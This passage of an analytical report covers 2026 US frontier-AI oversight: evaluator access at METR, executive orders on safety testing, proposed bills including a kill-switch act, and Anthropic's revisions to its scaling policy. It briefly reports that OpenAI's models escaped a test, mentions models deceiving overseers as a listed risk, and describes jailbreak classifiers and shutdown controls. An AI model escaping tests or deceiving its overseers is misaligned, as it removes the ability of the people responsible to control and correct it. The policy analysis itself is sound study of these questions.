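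Payment is a less important difference between METR and bank examiners than it seems. US banks help pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, which does little harm because they can't withhold the money or hire someone friendlier. METR does better on publication, since bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. But examiners can be effective without publishing because their agency can act on what they find. METR can do little except publish, so a redaction weakens its work much more.

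Legal power wouldn't be enough by itself either. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Expertise matters too, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR agreement in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Governments have struggled to hire people who know how to test these models, and METR already employs some. A law could guarantee access for private evaluators without making them civil servants.

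For now, access that a company grants can substitute for a public inspector only while the company is willing to be inspected. This voluntary access has produced better public information about OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models than the US institute has published. But it has not yet been tested by a serious dispute, in which an evaluator wants to report something that would make the company cancel a major release or face a lawsuit. An inspector's legal rights would matter most in such a dispute.

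At the end of 2025, METR and Apollo tested models by invitation, usually near release, and METR had begun to examine companies' own risk assessments. As of December 2026, METR has six people inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to admit assessors from four organizations, on narrower terms. Evaluators therefore have much more access, do much more testing, and publish more, though the companies can still remove important evidence. The evaluators cannot penalize a company, and none of the published terms requires training or a release to wait for their findings.

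## Federal orders on testing, from duty to invitation

No law gives METR or Apollo a right to information inside an AI company, but for about a year the US government had a legal right to some of it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he issued his own order on testing, which asks companies for more than Biden's did, but participation is voluntary.

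### The duty that ended

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

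Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce chose a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of the higher threshold, so the duty was mostly meant for models that developers had not yet built.

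Companies had to tell the government:

- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the reporting threshold for a model in less than twelve days.

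Only the last item on the list concerned evaluation. NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests could presumably comply by saying so. Commerce could not delay a training run because of a bad result, and the order did not require anyone to publish results.

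The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from it. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using the Act to compel reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a lasting rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office. A court might have doubted that a law about industrial mobilization could be used this way, but none ruled on the question.

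Trump called the requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. His revocation of the order ended companies' duty to report to Commerce on training plans, security, test results and large clusters. The order had never required companies to run tests or wait for the results. But without the reports, the government lost early notice of what developers were building, which officials would need before deciding that a training run was too dangerous.

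### Order 14409, clause by clause

The administration changed its mind about testing because of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about defending computer networks, including a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 deals with testing and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a system.

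The section's first clause requires a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The director must consult several officials named by title, none of them from the Commerce Department, where the US testing institute is housed.

In one respect, Trump's order is closer to the evaluation-centered program than anything Biden signed, because it relies on a capability threshold that the government sets and checks with tests. Biden's order relied on a quantity of computing. But Trump's threshold covers only cyber skills. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, or was good at deceiving its overseers, would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The process is classified, so the public can't find out where the threshold is, and developers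 learn the results only "as appropriate".

The second clause sets out an entirely voluntary process for models above the threshold. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The order is therefore written for a staged launch like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos, and the government might see a model well over a month before the public does. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the NSA two days of access, or none, and still comply.

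The third clause forbids reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers the development of models as well as their release, so it rules out a scaling condition at both points where the program's designers wanted one.

That clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. The government can still act under export-control law, as it did with the June directive on Mythos and Fable, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. Companies have no licensing rule to satisfy, but they can't be sure that good test results will keep the government from intervening.

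Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, but that overlooks the access agreements the institute had announced a month earlier. The more serious problem is that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. Meta and Amazon, for instance, were not among the five companies that had agreements with the institute in May. A gap would matter most if the company that declined had fallen out with the government or had something to hide.

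### The stronger draft

Trump had been due to sign a different version in May but postponed the signing. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, and it would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. If those were the main changes, the May draft was also voluntary, and it was stronger only in giving the government more time.

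The time allowed for testing matters. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 30. But the British institute found that open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months. A company that waited 90 days could lose half or more of its lead, so the executives who objected had a reason to. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged that the shorter period and the ban on licensing suggested the government wanted to see advanced models without approving them, which was better for industry.

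### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Three days later, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration finalized the framework that month but did not publish it. It was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

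Some of the framework should probably stay secret. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and thieves could use a list of models that had crossed the threshold to choose what to steal. But the public could safely know how long reviews last, who chooses the trusted partners, and what the government does when a model does worryingly well. The last matters most for judging the loss view. If the framework contains even a voluntary promise to hold back a release after such a result, the American program kept more of its original design than its critics think.

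Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether impartial experts conduct the reviews, as Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped they would.

### A "morally binding" accord

By September, AI executives were asking for regulation and Washington was in no hurry to provide it, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported. On 29 September Trump invited several of them to lunch. The result was a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and six executives:

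- Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- Sundar Pichai of Google;
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta;
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI;
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia;
- Elon Musk of xAI.

Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but is not among the signers listed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The accord contains four voluntary steps. Companies are to set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board then evaluates the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

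An auditor who checks a company's controls does not test whether its model is dangerous, so a company with undemanding controls that work perfectly would pass. The reported steps do not require companies to wait for the auditor before training or releasing a model, and there is no penalty for breaking the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". When reporters asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and suggested a committee of about ten people.

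The board committee may be the most useful part, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim later that they knew nothing. Shareholders or a state attorney general might use that warning against them in court. This enforcement is weak and slow, but it doesn't depend on the White House.

The accord also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Holden Karnofsky had proposed much the same sequence in 2024, with promises first and regulation later. Two years later, the federal government was still at the first stage. On the day of the accord, Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

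### The bill blocked the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had tried to pass a compulsory version. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and let the board examine new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. These details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

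Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure shows little about how many senators would have supported it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

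The blocked bill, which did not yet have a number, is easy to confuse with the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner had introduced in July. The July bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before the model went on sale. Developers who did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, less than a fifth of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture. The fine would deter a large developer only if officials set it well above the minimum.

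Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He also preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies preparing for the biggest stock-market launches in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits.

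Oddly, Cruz was negotiating a potentially tougher bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) described it as the only viable option before 2027. The draft would give developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

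Cruz and Warner may therefore disagree mainly about who decides and what happens to the states, rather than about whether Washington should be able to stop a model. Some other Republicans had gone further in public. Josh Hawley of Missouri called on national security grounds for mandatory testing before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

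### Proposals to delay or block a model

Federal law has never contained a scaling condition, so the 2026 proposals would put into law one that had existed only in company policies. They differ in what they would require of developers and in when the government could step in.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | Register models and give the NSA the weights 21 days before sale | Fine them for every day a model stays available in breach |
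| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models | Order emergency action against a dangerous system |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft, September | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and prove it on request | Block unsafe models |
| Warner's September bill | Write safety plans and give a new board access 45 days before release | Set and enforce technical standards |
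| Amodei's plan, November | Assess risks, admit outside testers, and wait before using a much stronger model to build the next | Block risky training |

Warner's September bill would impose a waiting period, not a scaling condition, because a harmless model and a dangerous one would both wait 45 days. The dangerous one would wait longer only if it failed a standard the board had already written. The original idea was a rule that would apply even when the people in charge would rather ignore it, but officials may choose not to use a power to block. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would hold some of these powers if they existed now, had already ruled out regulating models in 2025.

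Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The Homeland Security Department would give the shutdown orders, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill revives a requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047 that developers be able to shut a model down. The requirement would apply before release as well as after, though it would not stop anyone from creating a dangerous model. A rule about releases alone would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

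People inside the companies were also worried about what happens before release. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter asks for the means to slow down rather than for an immediate slowdown. That order is sensible because a government will find it hard to slow its own companies if it can't tell whether other countries are slowing down.

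Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

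Amodei's proposal comes closer to the original design than any other from 2026. It goes beyond most company policies by giving the decision to the government. It would also restrain development at the point where AI speeds up the making of its successors, which is where METR's October findings on Anthropic suggest restraint is most needed. Anthropic had by then dropped its own promise to pause, so Amodei was in effect asking Congress to impose on every developer a restraint that his company would no longer accept alone.

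David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators and formal risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But the compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the much stronger models that would be held back, and everyone else could use the time to catch up. A company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably have left out the wait. The charge would be more convincing if the final law dropped the wait but kept the evaluation and assessment requirements.

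### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally succeed Cruz as its chair. In October, the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out her six principles for governing frontier AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted the role she wants the federal government to play in testing.

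The new majority can do some things without Trump. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee could subpoena the secret framework or ask officials under oath why they delayed GPT-5.6, which might restore some public disclosure within months.

A scaling condition would take much longer. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, but it also noted the need for Trump's signature. The obvious bargain is a federal power to block models in exchange for overriding state laws, as in Cruz's draft. Democrats would have to decide whether a power that this administration might never use is worth giving up state laws that already bind companies.

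At the end of 2025, no federal order required or even invited frontier developers to report safety tests. Biden's reporting duty had ended eleven months earlier. As of December 2026, the NSA has authority to set a cyber threshold and the government officially invites companies to submit models before release, under a framework that was still secret in October. Six executives have promised audits of their companies' controls. The federal government asks for more access and testing than it did under Biden, but it has not restored the reporting duty or any penalty for refusing. Congress has not passed a scaling condition, though senators from both parties now want the government to be able to stop a model.

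## Anthropic's promise to pause

Senators from both parties now want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had voluntarily promised to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which contained the best-known scaling condition in the evaluation-centered program. The company removed that condition in February 2026. The loss view depends heavily on that decision, so it matters how much the promise required and why Anthropic dropped it.

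### Safety levels and the wording of the promise

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. A higher level meant a more dangerous model and stricter precautions. The policy covered only catastrophes, which it defined as harm caused directly by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

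| Level | What a model can do | Needed to train or store it | Needed to let people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, for example) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much help | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Training to refuse harmful requests; rules for users |
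| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat | Expert red teams fail to get dangerous help from it; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models too capable for it to handle under these rules. Security came first, because a thief could misuse even an unreleased model.

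Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company aimed to have the tests give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger threshold, so that the model could grow fourfold between tests without crossing it. If a test gave a warning and the security required for the next level wasn't ready, the company would stop training while staff checked for a false alarm. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

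The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition didn't count, and Anthropic ruled out in a footnote using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for a dangerous model of its own. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. When it wrote about the British government's version of the idea, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

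### A wider exception, before the politics changed

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It was stricter in one way, because Anthropic now had to show that a model was safely below each capability threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. The policy retained the promise to pause training, and in the worst case the company would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights. But Anthropic expected temporary safeguards to make such steps rare.

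A new footnote contained the wider exception for careless rivals. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if such a rival was about to cross a threshold, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 footnote had ruled out nearly the same excuse. Anthropic also dropped the promise about finances and promised only to prepare people inside the company for possible pauses.

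Anthropic also found it hard to follow its own rules exactly. It disclosed that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other tests, and in one field had not designed its tests to give the sixfold margin. These were small failures, and the company deserves credit for reporting them. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by loosening the rules, including allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

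In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each safety level before building models that needed the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct steps. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Critics noticed the trend at the time. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as the company was preparing to use ASL-3 for the first time.

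### May 2025: the one full use

The model was Claude Opus 4. The main danger was that it might help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had set lines in advance for most of its tests. Anthropic published these results, among others:

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: people with the model against people with only the internet | 2.8 times the score or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
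| First long virology task | Below 50% is reassuring; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was an older model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

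The planning trial came closest to measuring the actual danger. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, and every plan contained a critical failure. Anthropic still decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

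That was a sensible decision, because the trial couldn't have settled the matter. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to more than 6, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. And because the comparison group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, which is below the upper threshold.

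Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the model. They thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but its errors would still have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 and concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it tested at the same time, did not need ASL-3.

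The most important new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic worried less about Claude revealing single facts than about universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because a user would need many exchanges with Claude over a long time to make a weapon. It paid outsiders to look for such tricks and fixed the weaknesses behind the few they found. Vetted scientists could apply for exemptions from the blocking.

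Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve any access to the model's weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out a file as large as the weights. Anthropic did not claim it could stop a determined foreign government.

Every step short of a pause therefore worked much as the program's designers had hoped. Anthropic was already building the safeguards in October 2024. It later judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it launched before Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it expected its next models to come close, so it decided to have the safeguards ready in advance. The fear of having to pause may well have helped motivate this work. But no one has reported that Anthropic delayed the launch of Opus 4, so while the episode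 is good evidence that the policy produced safeguards, it is not evidence that the company would have paused without them.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced version 2.2, which was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training, or withdraw a model, if required safeguards are missing; possible exception if a rival is less careful | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards |
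| Security | ASL-3 in place; ASL-4, against state hackers, expected at higher thresholds | ASL-3 kept; protection against state hackers recommended to the whole industry |
| AI research | One threshold for replacing a junior researcher; another for doubling the pace of AI progress | Only the doubling threshold |
| Argument that misaligned models are under control | Required at the junior-researcher threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
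| Risk Reports | None; summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | Every three to six months, covering overall risk and some unreleased models |
| Roadmap | None | Public safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but need not meet |
| External review | Advice from experts; yearly check that the company followed its procedures | Yearly check kept; public review of a Risk Report if a model is highly capable and the report is heavily redacted |

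The two conditions for a delay do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A lead is also hard to establish, because Anthropic must have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Anthropic overestimated its lead with Mythos, whose cyber abilities OpenAI matched within weeks. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that reach the AI research threshold. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not trigger them, although Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models.

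Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold at a convenient time, when it was about to owe the public the argument for safety that the threshold would have required. On 10 February, it had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold. But it added, as it had when it launched Opus 4.5, that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Doing so also took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground.

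The surviving threshold is much higher. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute for the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of that growth in a single year would be an increase of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

Version 3.0 also stopped mentioning cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed as a danger to keep assessing. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. The company's clearest act of restraint so far came after it had dropped the promise to pause, and concerned a danger its policy no longer covered. This suggests that Anthropic can hold back a model without a written rule, but it also means that outsiders had no rule for judging when the restriction should end.

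The new reports are an improvement. Williams and Freund point out that no other frontier company explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve any report that justifies a decision largely by the risks rivals already impose. But the company still chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

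### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is better than saying nothing, but the promise is almost impossible to break because it only requires Anthropic to consider pausing.

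Version 3.2 is more useful because it lets the Trust order an external review and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made a redaction, but Anthropic now has to show the complete report to only at least 200 of its regular staff instead of all of them. The smaller readership matters because employees who can compare the complete and redacted reports are one of the few checks on what the company leaves out.

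Anthropic has also rewritten the AI research threshold twice. A model now reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to increase further. AI help that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count.

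If METR was right in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, the company is at or near the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. Under version 2.2, a model that did this would have needed security able to stop state hackers. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop training unless it used the exception for rivals. Under version 3.4, it has to keep working on its safety goals and get an outside review if it redacts its report heavily. It must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its comparable rivals are careful.

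### Do Anthropic's reasons hold up?

One of several reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that test results had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and the Opus 4 results support this. But Anthropic had already solved that problem for its own decisions in version 2.0, by treating a model as dangerous until it could show otherwise. Under that rule, ambiguous results meant Anthropic had to add safeguards sooner, so they aren't a good reason to drop the pause. They did ruin the hope that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, since a government is unlikely to restrict an industry because one company can't rule out that its model is dangerous.

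Williams and Freund describe a better version of the argument. If crossing a threshold would force a company to spend enormous sums or halt, the company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Ambiguous test results make that conclusion easier to reach. This is a serious flaw in any policy that lets a developer judge its own tests, but the obvious remedy is to have someone else judge them. Anthropic seems to agree, since version 3.0 recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

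Another reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that reaching the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The example is slightly misleading, because the ASL-4 security that version 2.2 required at the higher thresholds corresponds to RAND's fourth level, not its fifth, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more than ASL-4. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it was right not to. But under the original policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time, and it was withdrawing that promise because it might soon have to keep it.

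Anthropic's strongest argument is that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A pause by one company out of several might give the world very little extra time, and the company that paused would probably be one of the more careful. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast, though a plausible one.

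The argument also has a weakness that Anthropic recognized in 2023. Every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Besides slowing one company down, a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have led governments to restrain every developer, as Williams and Freund point out. Reporting a high risk and then defending the release will not have the same effect.

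### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change" in the new version, according to Williams and Freund. He defended it by arguing that ASL-3 had already taken a great deal of work, that the highest security standards were out of reach, and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as promised, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would give it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. In return, they wanted more from Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and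 stronger lobbying for regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding that the whole experiment with such policies was over. Criticism of Anthropic reached a much larger audience on 18 November 2026, when a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the company's dropped promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

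Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. There is no public case of the company training or releasing a model when the policy in force required a pause. It changed the policy openly, and it had disclosed in a 2024 footnote that the commitment depended on what rivals did. But Anthropic had rejected that condition in the 2023 version and had advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature, so people who relied on that version have good reason to feel misled.

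The distinction matters less for the future. A promise is useful because it is supposed to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic has shown that it will reconsider such a promise as that moment approaches, so governments and rivals should give less weight to the next one.

### Politics or competition?

Anthropic partly blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the change, and some of its staff agreed, but competition explains the timing better. The company added the exception for rivals three weeks before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and had already dropped the promise about finances. Version 3.0 itself attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no developer can keep the world safe by acting alone. Anthropic mentioned the political climate only in the accompanying announcement. It left the pause commitment in place for the first 13 months of Trump's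 second term, then removed the commitment after finding it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had reached the junior-researcher threshold.

Even a friendlier government probably would not have had a binding rule ready by February 2026. Joe Biden's executive order set no condition on scaling, and in 2024 California's Democratic governor vetoed the state's attempt to set one. Without a rule that stopped its rivals too, Anthropic would have faced the same choice as its models approached the higher thresholds.

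Politics probably affected when Anthropic acted and how confidently. A company that expects Congress to bind its competitors within a year or two might keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage until then, but after 2025 that expectation was hard to defend. Most likely, competition would have ended the unconditional promise anyway, and the political shift in Washington removed the best reason to wait. Anthropic did not restore the promise when Washington took a renewed interest in testing in mid-2026, but this is only weak evidence against the political explanation, because voluntary tests do nothing to stop a rival.

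At the end of 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, with an exception if rivals were careless, and it was using ASL-3 protections. As of December 2026, it has kept those protections and publishes much more about its risks, and METR has checked some of what it publishes. But it now promises to delay a model only in two situations, which may never arise. Its chief executive is asking Congress to make the whole industry wait.

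## What the other companies promised

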